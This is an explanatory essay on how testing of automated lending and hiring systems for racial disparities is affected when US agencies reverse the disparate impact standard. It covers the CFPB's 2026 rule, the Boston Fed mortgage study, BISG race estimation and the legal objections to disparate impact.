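# Can AI Evaluation Regimes Survive Political Reversal of Their Underlying Metrics?

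## What does it mean to reverse the metric behind an evaluation?

Companies that use automated systems to decide who gets a loan, a job or an insurance policy often have to test those systems for particular faults. A legislature or agency chooses what they must measure, usually because the law treats some level of it as a wrong. In the United States the best-developed example is the racial gap, the difference between the rates at which a lender or employer accepts white applicants and others. From 1971, courts, Congress and federal agencies built a body of law under which such a gap could count against a company even if it had intended no harm. In 2025 and 2026 federal agencies rejected that law, and the lenders, employers and statisticians who had organised their testing around it had to work out what the tests were now for.

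Credit card lending went through this reversal in fifteen months. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises consumer lenders, published its examiners' findings on card companies' credit scoring models, some of which used machine learning. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), Black and Hispanic applicants had disproportionately worse outcomes than white applicants in both approvals and pricing, and certain models contributed to these gaps. The examiners told the companies to test their models for such gaps, document the business need each model served, and look for alternative models that would meet the need with a smaller gap. The companies had begun to comply when, on April 22, 2026, the bureau issued a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the 1974 statute its examiners had been applying,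 creates no liability for unintentional gaps, according to the summary of the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule changed the legal meaning of a lender's test result without changing the models or the applicants' results.

A reversal is a political or legal decision of this kind: the quantity that an evaluation measures stops being a legitimate ground for action.

### The six parts of an evaluation regime

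An evaluation regime is the whole arrangement for testing a system, and it has six parts. For the card companies, the quantity was the difference in approvals and prices between racial groups, and the standard was the legal test for when a difference becomes a violation. The data were application records and some way of knowing or estimating each applicant's race. The duty was the examiners' instruction to test, the checking body was the CFPB, and the consequence ranged from an order to improve to a referral for enforcement. A government can remove or replace any of the six and keep the rest, and American governments and courts have done so with each at some point.

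In 1989, the Supreme Court changed which gap employment lawyers had to measure. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the staff in better jobs were white. A lower court had accepted that contrast as enough to open a case, but the Supreme Court required the workers to identify the particular hiring practice that had caused the disparity. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts this history. It is an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal views executive agencies follow and courts may ignore.

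Standards belong to particular statutes, so one can be removed while a similar one remains. The CFPB's rule covers credit cards, personal loans and most car loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that mortgage lenders still face liability for unintended gaps under the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 statute against housing discrimination. A bank that offers both credit cards and mortgages can therefore run the same test on its model for each, but face liability for unintended gaps only in the mortgage model.

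A government can also stop collecting data without changing the law that the data helps to enforce. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have filed a yearly count of their workers by sex, race and job category with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish that report and five related ones. The proposal would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the statute the reports help to enforce.

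The opposite happened in banking, where the duty ended but the data is still collected. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in July 2025 that its examiners would no longer request or review a bank's own analysis of unintended racial gaps. Its examiners still search mortgage records, which include applicants' race, for signs of intentional discrimination, according to the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025).

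President Trump removed two Democratic commissioners from the checking body, the EEOC, soon after taking office, and it lacked a quorum for much of 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*. The text of Title VII did not change, but the consequence of violating it weakened in April 2025, when Executive Order 14281 told every agency to "deprioritize" enforcement against unintended disparities and to review existing court settlements based on them. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that private individuals could still sue employers.

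Which part is removed matters because some parts are easier to restore than others. A later president can fill empty seats within months, but a national count of workers is hard to reconstruct for a year in which employers filed no counts.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, published by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, fourteen state attorneys general give the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Disparate impact, which credit lawyers call the "effects test", means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that applies to everyone. Some statutes make disparate impact unlawful unless the company can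 justify the rule.

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

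Lawyers still disagree about why the gap mattered in *Griggs*, and the answer affects what a reversal would change. One reading is that an unnecessary barrier that falls mainly on one group is wrong in itself, whatever the intent behind it. The Office of Legal Counsel prefers to treat the gap as a means of detecting hidden intent. It points out that Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are suggestive, but this reading fits poorly with the Court's statement that Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Someone who accepts the second reading can keep measuring gaps as evidence of intent while denying that a gap is ever the offence.

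For automated systems, the choice between the two theories often decides the case, because a model has no motive and its developers may never have given it race as an input. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that a software vendor's screening tool rejected older, disabled and Black candidates at statistically significant rates. According to the law firm Potomac Law, the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination for lack of evidence of intent but allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed.

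A gap has never been enough to establish disparate impact. Congress wrote the employment version of the test into Title VII in 1991, and it has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap.

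The credit version combined the last two steps. As *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models* (Financial Services Perspectives, 2025) paraphrases it, a lender had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet by less disparate means.

Most of the argument is about how demanding each step should be. The Office of Legal Counsel kept all three steps in its 2026 opinion but concluded that only irrational or arbitrary practices, with no plausible connection to the job, should fail the second. It also wanted workers to prove that any alternative would be equally effective, taking cost into account. The National Women's Law Center (2026), which defends disparate impact, describes the third step more simply, as a different policy that would meet the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm. An agency that adopts the Office's reading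 can remove most of the standard's force without changing the statute.

### What an adverse impact ratio can and cannot establish

The usual summary of a gap between groups is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. If a hypothetical lender approves 700 of 1,000 white applicants and 490 of 1,000 Black applicants, the approval rates are 0.70 and 0.49, and the ratio is 0.49 / 0.70 = 0.70.

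Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The rule concerns hiring and does not bind lenders, but the same calculation works for loan approvals. This lender would have had to approve 560 Black applicants, 70 more than it did, to reach 0.80.

A ratio of 0.70 means that the lender approves Black applicants at seven-tenths of the white rate, and with a sample this large, chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. If the lender had instead approved 14 of 20 white applicants and 10 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio would be almost the same (0.71), but approving four more Black applicants would erase the gap, and luck could easily explain it.

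The ratio leaves the cause open. Suppose the invented lender sorts applicants into two bands by credit score and treats everyone within a band alike:

| Score band | White applicants | White approvals | Black applicants | Black approvals | Approval rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 540 | 180 | 162 | 90% |
| Low | 400 | 160 | 820 | 328 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 | 490 | 70% and 49% |

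The ratio within each band is 1.00, so the whole gap comes from the different numbers of white and Black applicants in the two bands. An examiner looking for disparate treatment would find no evidence of it in these figures. An examiner looking for disparate impact would first identify reliance on the score as the practice that produces the gap, then ask whether the score predicts default and whether something else predicts it equally well. If another model predicted default equally well and approved 700 white and 574 Black applicants, the ratio would rise to 0.82. A lender that refused to switch to that model would risk liability under the old effects test, but could keep the original under a test of intent alone.

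Comparing approvals instead of denials can also make a lender look fairer. If a lender approves 98% of white applicants and 96% of Black applicants, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, close to parity, although the lender denies Black applicants twice as often. The ratio is still worth computing, but limits like these are why the law added further steps.

### A ladder of reversals

The six levels of reversal below run from mildest to most severe for a company that wants to keep testing.

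1. An agency stops enforcing. Executive Order 14281 had this effect across the federal government. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was no longer using disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, before its new rule took effect, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes.
2. An agency withdraws guidance. The EEOC appears to have taken down a document on assessing hiring software for disparate impact, Potomac Law observed. It has also sent its proposed rescission of the 1978 Guidelines, the home of the four-fifths rule, to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers lose their instructions at this point but keep their obligations under the statute.
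3. An agency rewrites a binding rule. Besides the CFPB, the Education Department did this in July 2026. It will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group of students as discriminatory unless the harm is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported.
4. A legislature repeals the statute. Congress has not repealed the 1991 provision in Title VII. Courts can come close to the same result by interpretation: in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court ended private disparate impact suits under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money.
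5. An authority declares it unlawful to act on the metric. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance.
6. A government puts an opposing metric in place of the old one. Examiners would then look for lenders that had adjusted a model because of race, and count each adjustment as a fault.

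The biggest change is between the fourth rung and the fifth. Up to and including repeal, a company may choose to test its model and change it if it dislikes the result. On the fifth rung, making that change can itself be an offence. If the invented lender adopted the model with the 0.82 ratio because of the gap, a regulator who applied the Office's reasoning about employment to credit could treat the switch as disparate treatment of white applicants, whereas under the effects test the lender could be in violation for refusing to switch.

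Part of this rung predates the present dispute. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outscored the others. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. *Ricci* still allowed employers to respond to a gap when they had such a basis, and the 2026 opinion gives them much less room to do so. The opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intent, so it mainly targets the response to a measurement rather than the measuring. That may not reassure employers, since Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported within two weeks that the opinion was complicating decisions about whether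 to keep testing at all.

Governments do not have to climb the rungs in order. Federal agencies reached the fifth rung in employment law while the statute on the fourth was still in force. In *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, Zheliabovskii (2026) pointed out that the opinion neither changed Title VII nor ended private claims under it. An agency can therefore object when an employer corrects for disparate impact, while workers can still sue if it doesn't.

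The sixth rung is so far mostly hypothetical in credit. The closest example is a provision of the CFPB's April 2026 rule on special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for groups they consider underserved. The rule forbids creditors from defining those groups by race, colour, national origin or sex. Examiners once checked a lender's results for signs that it paid too little attention to race, and the rule now gives them a reason to check whether the lender's programmes pay too much.

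### Shortage, error and reversal

Evaluations can also end because an agency runs short of money or staff, or decides that one requirement duplicates another. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed dropping its Fair Housing Home Loan Data System because it considered the data collection largely duplicative, according to Reg Report's *OCC addresses exam procedures for community banks* (2025). The proposal would remove data about fair lending, but the agency did not claim that the data measure the wrong thing.

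A metric can also turn out to be inaccurate. When lenders have no record of borrowers' race, analysts often estimate it from surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). If the estimates misclassify too many people, the computed gap between racial groups will be wrong, and the remedy is a better estimate or better records. Critics and defenders of disparate impact can agree on that remedy, because anyone who criticizes the estimates as inaccurate assumes that the true gap is worth knowing.

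The cases differ in what would restore the evaluation. A shortage can be fixed with money and an error with better measurement. Neither helps after a reversal, and a more accurate figure may even hurt the company that holds it.

Real decisions are harder to classify because officials often give several reasons at once. In its proposal to end the workforce reports, the EEOC argued that the data were unnecessary for enforcement and that collecting them burdened both employers and the commission. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEOC also said the requirement might promote discrimination instead of reducing it. The complaint about burden is ordinary, since a shorter form or a higher size threshold could address it. The complaint about promoting discrimination is characteristic of a reversal because it would apply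 to a form of any length.

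## How did fair lending come to depend on disparate impact statistics?

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 mainly to stop lenders from refusing credit to women, and the original statute covered only sex and marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Neither version mentions an effects test. The statute forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The argument that this wording also covers unintended disparities came largely from the committee reports on the 1976 amendments, which cited *Griggs* and later employment decisions as guides.

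The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the rules under ECOA at the time, adopted that reading in 1977. Its Regulation B stated that Congress had intended "an 'effects test' concept, as outlined in the employment field". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group for borrowers, quotes the passage in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It also quotes an official commentary, which cites the relevant pages of the Senate and House reports but says only that ECOA and the regulation "may prohibit" a practice that is discriminatory in effect.

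In 1991, Congress wrote the disparate impact test for employment into Title VII, which gave it a firmer legal basis. In credit, the test still rested on a regulation that an agency could amend, supported by a few pages of legislative history. When the CFPB proposed to drop the test, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) again cited Senate reports from 1973 and 1976.

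### Mortgage records and the Boston study

Few statistics were available for the effects test in its early years. Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) in 1975, after community activists complained that banks had marked off areas of cities where they would not lend. The act made banks report how many mortgages they made and where. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) considered these early records of little use for judging banks, partly because they had no information on individual applicants. In 1989 Congress amended the act to make lenders also report each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether they had approved the loan.

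The first records of this kind covered 1990. Nationwide, lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants, and in Boston they denied high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white ones. Lenders responded that the records omitted credit histories, debts and other facts they used in their decisions.

Munnell and her colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, set out to collect the missing facts. They asked 131 lenders for 38 further pieces of information on all their Black and Hispanic applicants from 1990 and on a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. They dropped withdrawn applications, refinancings and incomplete files, which left 3,062 applications. Lenders had denied 28.1% of the Black and Hispanic applicants in this group and 10.3% of the white applicants, a ratio of 2.7 to 1.

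The economists then fitted a logit regression, a standard model for outcomes with two possible values. If p is the probability that a lender denies an application, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c × race

The x terms are facts such as the applicant's debts, credit history and loan-to-value ratio (the loan amount divided by the home's appraised value). Race is 1 for Black and Hispanic applicants and 0 for white applicants. A computer finds the weights that best fit the lenders' actual decisions. If race made no difference after accounting for the other facts, c would be close to zero. It was 0.68, which means that being Black or Hispanic roughly doubled the odds of denial compared with an otherwise identical white applicant.

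Munnell and colleagues estimated that lenders would have denied 17% of minority applicants if their finances had matched those of white applicants, compared with the 11% of white applicants lenders actually denied. Financial and property characteristics therefore explained much of the original gap, but minority applicants were still about 1.6 times as likely to be denied. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 1996 gives different figures because it starts from minority applicants' finances, which were weaker on average. According to the Boston Fed (2020), lenders rejected 28% of minority applicants and would have rejected 20% of white applicants with the same characteristics.

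The files also suggested how the gap arose. Minority applicants with spotless records had a 97% chance of approval, but fewer than one in five borrowers of any race had a spotless record. For everyone else, the loan officer had to decide whether a large down payment made up for heavy debts, or whether a late payment had a good excuse. The economists concluded that lenders seemed more willing to overlook flaws in white applicants' records.

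Critics attacked the study almost at once, pointing to errors in its data. Reason's *Regulation* (1994), a hostile account of the study and the policies that followed it, reports that the economist David Horne found errors in 58% of the files where a lender had denied an applicant the model rated likely to succeed. Day and Liebowitz (1998) reported in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities* that the evidence of discrimination disappeared once they removed the most severe irregularities from the data.

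Two OCC economists, Glennon and Stengel (1994), agreed in *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study* that the data contained many errors, but still found a large race effect after correcting the obvious ones and trying several other versions of the model. They attributed about half of the gap in denials to finances and neighbourhoods and the other half to differences in treatment, and called their conclusion a "qualified confirmation".

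Other critics thought the model lacked important variables. In American Banker's *Boston Fed's Bias Study Was Deeply Flawed*, the economist Mark Zandi added several, including the presence of a cosigner and whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines. The excess in minority denials fell from 60% to 23%, and then to 14% after he corrected errors such as a loan-to-value ratio of 946%. But the guidelines variable is a doubtful addition because it records the lender's own judgement. If loan officers read white applicants' histories more generously, controlling for that judgement would hide the discrimination the study was meant to measure.

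A more theoretical objection was that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority applicants who got loans should default less often, and foreclosure figures for Boston neighbourhoods showed no such pattern. Browne and Tootell, two of the study's economists, replied in 1995 that average default rates are weak evidence of the standard lenders apply to borderline applicants. Suppose a lender accepts white applicants with up to a 5% risk of default and minority applicants with up to 4%. If most of the white borrowers have risks near 1% and most of the minority borrowers near 3%, the minority borrowers will default more often on average despite the stricter limit.

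The Boston result is reasonable evidence of unequal treatment in 1990, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the controls, and the result may be a poor guide to lending now. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential data on more recent applications and finds that observable risk explains most of the racial gap in denials. A gap of one to two percentage points remains, at least partly because of risk factors missing from the data.

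### How an examiner tests a loan book

Regulators acted before economists had settled their dispute over the study. In October 1992, the month the study was released, the federal bank regulators issued the *Interagency Policy Statement on Fair Mortgage Lending Practices* (1992), which raised concerns about differences in approval rates. Examiners began using advanced statistical techniques after the study, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Measuring Pricing Bias in Mortgages* (1998).

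In April 1994 ten federal agencies, including the Justice Department, HUD and the FTC, adopted the *Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending*. They cited the Boston study as evidence that race was a factor in some lending decisions, and told lenders that disparate impact could violate ECOA or the Fair Housing Act. They also said that raw HMDA data could raise "red flags" about a lender but could not prove discrimination.

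After a red flag, an examiner can collect the lender's loan files and run a regression like the one in Boston, with the credit factors that this lender uses. If a large difference between groups still remains after accounting for these factors, it suggests that loan officers treated similar applicants differently, or that the regression omits something they considered.

The examiner can then compare files by hand. The 2009 interagency procedures, published by the FDIC (the federal deposit insurer), direct examiners to marginal applicants, because discrimination is more likely when an applicant is neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. For each reason the lender gave for denials, the examiner's benchmark is the denied minority applicant who came closest to qualifying. Any approved white applicant who was no better qualified than the benchmark is an "overlap" that the lender has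 to explain.

The comparison is difficult because loan officers' help can change the figures in the file. In one example from the procedures, a lender approved an applicant whose debt payments were 42% of income and denied a minority applicant at 46%. The lender had reached the 42% by counting short-term overtime pay. The same allowance would have lowered the denied applicant's figure to 41%, so the lender had turned down the stronger applicant, even though the original figures appeared to justify the decision.

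Small lenders may have too few minority applicants for a pattern to appear, and almost every denied file contains some flaw that could justify the decision. Browne and Tootell argued that this made discrimination very hard to find by reviewing files one at a time, which was a large part of the case for using statistics.

Examiners use both the regression and the file comparison to look for unequal treatment of similar applicants, which is evidence of disparate treatment. Disparate impact requires a different analysis. The 1994 policy statement gives the example of a lender that makes no home loans below $60,000, a rule that excludes a disproportionate number of minority applicants because of their incomes or local house prices. If the examiner controls for loan size, the leftover gap disappears because loan size fully explains those refusals. To detect the rule's effect, the examiner has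 to drop that control, count how many people in each group the rule excludes, and ask the lender to justify the rule.

This second analysis became more important as software took over lending decisions. A program that applies one formula to every applicant leaves little room for the favours that the Boston economists inferred, so a comparison of similar applicants will usually find less unequal treatment. Any remaining gap comes from the formula's inputs and weights, and the effects test was the examiners' main legal ground for questioning them.

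### Car loans and the Ally settlement

Mortgage examiners know most applicants' race. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains that Regulation B generally forbids non-mortgage lenders to ask for it. This rule keeps race out of credit decisions, but it also removes the data needed to check the results for racial disparities.

The CFPB ran into this problem with car loans. Most buyers who borrow through a dealer have no direct contact with the lender. The dealer sends the application to a finance company, which quotes a "buy rate" based on the borrower's credit risk. The dealer may then charge the borrower a higher rate and keep part of the difference. If the finance company quotes 5% and the dealer writes the contract at 6.5%, the markup is 1.5 percentage points, and the borrower may not know about it.

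Congress had largely exempted car dealers from the CFPB's authority when it created the bureau in 2010. In March 2013 the bureau issued Bulletin 2013-02, which addressed the finance companies instead. The bulletin warned that these companies could be liable under ECOA for racial gaps in markups if they let dealers set the markups and paid them from the proceeds. It suggested that companies monitor and limit dealers' discretion, or pay dealers another way, such as a flat fee per loan.

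The bureau and the Justice Department settled with Ally, one of the largest car lenders, that December. They alleged that Black borrowers had paid markups about 0.29 percentage points higher than white borrowers, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points higher, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 points higher. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty without admitting the allegations. The agencies said about 235,000 borrowers were affected. Nobody had recorded these borrowers' race, so the agencies had estimated it with BISG.

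### How BISG estimates race

BISG combines two public facts about the US population: how the people with a given surname divide by race, and where the members of each racial group live. In the formula, r is a racial or ethnic group, s is a surname and g is a geographic area:

P(r | g, s) = p(r | s) × q(g | r) / Σ [p(r′ | s) × q(g | r′)]

The term p(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and q(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. The sum covers all six groups in the census surname list, so that the probabilities add up to one.

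The CFPB illustrates the method with a person named Smith who lives in California. The product column below shows the two shares multiplied together, and dividing each product by the column's total gives the estimate.

| Group | Share of people named Smith | Share of group living in California | Product | BISG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 0.0580 | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 0.0134 | 16.6% |
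| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.0043 | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.0029 | 3.5% |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.0013 | 1.7% |
| American Indian/Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.0007 | 0.8% |

The probability that this Smith is Black falls from 22.2% to 16.6% because a relatively small share of Black Americans live in California. In real examinations, the CFPB used much smaller areas, usually census block groups, which made the address more informative. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. If Black people named Jones were more likely than other Black people to live in a particular neighbourhood, the estimates for that neighbourhood would be inaccurate.

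The bureau added up borrowers' probabilities of belonging to each group instead of assigning each borrower to one, so two people who each had a 50% chance of being Black counted as one Black borrower. *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), by the consultancy Edgeworth Economics, gives the example of a Ms. Smith in a mostly white part of Washington, D.C., who would have counted in the Ally analysis as about three-quarters of a white borrower and one-fifth of a Black borrower.

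To test the method, the CFPB ran it on 190,435 mortgage applications that recorded race. The estimates added up to 14,262 Black applicants, but only 11,871 had reported being Black, an overcount of 20%. The overcount for Hispanic applicants was 4%. The bureau suggested that the method may have overcounted because it used figures for the whole population, while mortgage applicants are disproportionately white.

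Industry critics emphasized the overcount, and in 2026 the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* listed BISG among "dodgy statistical methodologies". The CFPB's 2014 paper had already argued that the alternatives were worse. The estimated Black share of its mortgage sample was 10.0% using surnames alone, 8.1% using addresses alone and 7.5% using BISG, compared with a reported share of 6.2%. *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018), by an OCC economist, later compared several methods on mortgage data and found that BISG predicted reported race best.

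The bureau also defended its use of fractions. Some analysts count a borrower as belonging to a group only if the probability is at least 80%, and the CFPB showed that this rule would have undercounted Hispanic applicants by 25%. By its figures, the rule would also have missed 61% of the applicants who reported being Black, since only 4,630 of those 11,871 people had a probability of 80% or more.

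These results make BISG a sensible choice when nobody has recorded race, but they don't show that it measures a small price gap accurately. An overcount inflates the number of people to whom a lender seems to owe compensation. Its effect on the estimated gap is harder to predict. Sorting people into the wrong groups tends to make a real gap look smaller, but if dealers in mostly Black neighbourhoods charge everyone more, white borrowers there will have both higher markups and higher estimated probabilities of being Black, and the analysis will attribute the neighbourhood's prices to race. The alleged gaps were only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, so either error could matter.

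### Congress disapproves the bulletin

Lenders and dealers also objected that the CFPB had tried to change a whole market through a bulletin, without the public comment period that a formal rule requires. This objection eventually succeeded, although the statistical ones had not. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel an agency's rule by simple majorities in both chambers if the president signs the resolution. Congress usually has only months to act, but that period doesn't start until the agency submits the rule to Congress. The CFPB had never submitted the bulletin because the agency did not consider it a rule.

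In December 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, concluded that the bulletin was a rule after all, so Congress could vote on it even though it was more than four years old. The Senate passed the resolution 51 to 47, the House passed it 234 to 175, and President Trump signed it on May 21, 2018.

A disapproval lasts longer than an ordinary repeal. The agency may not reissue the rule, or issue a new one, in "substantially the same form" unless Congress later passes a law that specifically authorises it. The bar would still have applied if an election changed the CFPB's leadership. The act does not define "substantially the same", so a later director who wanted to revive the guidance would have had to guess how different a new version must be.

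However, Congress had overturned only the bulletin, which contained the CFPB's written instructions to one industry. The legal theory behind it survived. In a June 2018 letter, AFSA (2018), a trade association for consumer lenders, acknowledged that ECOA, Regulation B's effects test and an earlier CFPB bulletin on lending discrimination all remained in effect. The resolution also did not undo the Ally settlement or outlaw BISG, so that method of measurement was still available.

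### Housing law and the Supreme Court

Mortgage lenders were also subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the effects test gained a stronger legal basis. In February 2013 HUD, which administers the act, issued a rule with a three-step test much like the one in employment law.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the act covered disparate impact until June 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. A Dallas non-profit argued that the state had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the act permits disparate impact claims. According to NCLC's summary, the majority relied on the statute's wording and purpose, on its reading of similar laws, and on the fact that Congress had amended the act after every federal appeals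 court to consider the question had accepted disparate impact.

The majority also limited the theory. Besides showing a statistical disparity, plaintiffs had to identify the policy that caused it, a requirement the Court called "robust causality". Defendants had to be allowed to explain the valid interests behind their policies, and only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" were unlawful. The majority worried that without such limits, organisations might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge dismissed it in 2016 because the non-profit had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

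HUD under the first Trump administration cited these limits when it rewrote its rule in September 2020. Before seeing the defendant's records, plaintiffs would have had to allege that a policy was arbitrary and unnecessary. The rule also created a defence for predictive models, which would have covered many credit scores and insurance formulas. On October 25, a day before the rule was due to take effect, a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended it nationwide. He found that HUD had probably failed to justify the changes, several of which went beyond anything in *Inclusive Communities*.

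The 2013 rule therefore stayed in force, although insurers were challenging it in other courts. HUD formally restored its standard in March 2023, under President Biden. The attempted reversal in 2020 set HUD's work on its own rule back by more than two years but removed none of the plaintiffs' rights. Even if the 2020 rule had taken effect, the Supreme Court's reading of the statute would still have applied.

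ECOA had no such protection. The Supreme Court had never decided whether it covers disparate impact, and the reasoning of *Inclusive Communities* could count against reading it that way. The majority had relied partly on the Fair Housing Act's wording, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling and so covers the results of a decision as well as the motive for it. ECOA has no comparable phrase. On the day the president signed the 2018 resolution, the CFPB's acting director, Mick Mulvaney, pointed to this distinction and said that the bureau would re-examine what ECOA requires. He left office without changing Regulation B, which still contained the Federal Reserve's 1977 sentence at the end of 2024.

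## Are the objections to disparate impact sound?

The Federal Reserve's 1977 sentence stood for almost fifty years without the Supreme Court deciding whether it was right. In the summer of 2026, federal lawyers set out the case against it and against disparate impact generally in three documents. On June 9, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the EEOC's version of disparate impact was unconstitutional. Three days later, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the office told the FTC that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. The FTC agreed in an August policy statement and added its own objections. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others, and they call for different changes in the law.

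### Does liability for gaps make companies decide by race?

Courts read the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection as forbidding governments to treat people differently by race except in very narrow circumstances. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the guarantee does not forbid a neutral law that happens to burden one race more than another. Lawyers long believed that Congress could go further and ban disparate impact, according to *Civil Rights Act, Title VII* (2009), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*. But Primus (2003), in *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact*, was already asking whether equal protection might prohibit such bans because they are openly concerned with race.

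In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' exam for fear that Black candidates would sue, even though it had checked that the exam tested only job-related knowledge. The Court decided the case under Title VII alone. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but wrote separately about the constitutional question his colleagues had avoided. He argued that when a racial gap would otherwise break the law, Title VII requires an employer to examine the racial results of its practices and choose between those practices because of the results. The government may not make such racial decisions itself, so Scalia doubted that it could order private employers to make them.

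The Office of Legal Counsel adopted this argument and added that disparate impact liability gives employers a reason to hire by quota. Almost any job requirement excludes more of one group than another, so nearly every employer is open to a claim. Under the 1978 Guidelines, such an employer is expected to prove that its test is valid, and the Guidelines list 34 essential requirements for one kind of validation study. Hiring to match group proportions is cheaper than validating a test. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in 1975 that applying the EEOC's guidelines too rigidly could leave employers little choice but to use a quota.

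Gail Heriot, a law professor and member of the US Commission on Civil Rights, calls the pressure "soft coercion". *Disparate Impact and the Soft Coercion of the Uniform Guidelines* explains that the Guidelines offered employers protection from federal enforcement if their overall hiring matched the local labour market, and prudent employers made sure that it did. New Haven's decision was unusual because it was public. Most people who lose out when an employer drops a test never learn of it, so they cannot sue. Lenders make a similar complaint. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block a New Jersey disparate impact rule, which it said would force lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

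The incentive is real, but neither Heriot nor the Office measures how often employers act on it. The Supreme Court kept disparate impact but limited it in *Inclusive Communities*, partly so that quotas would not become the safest course.

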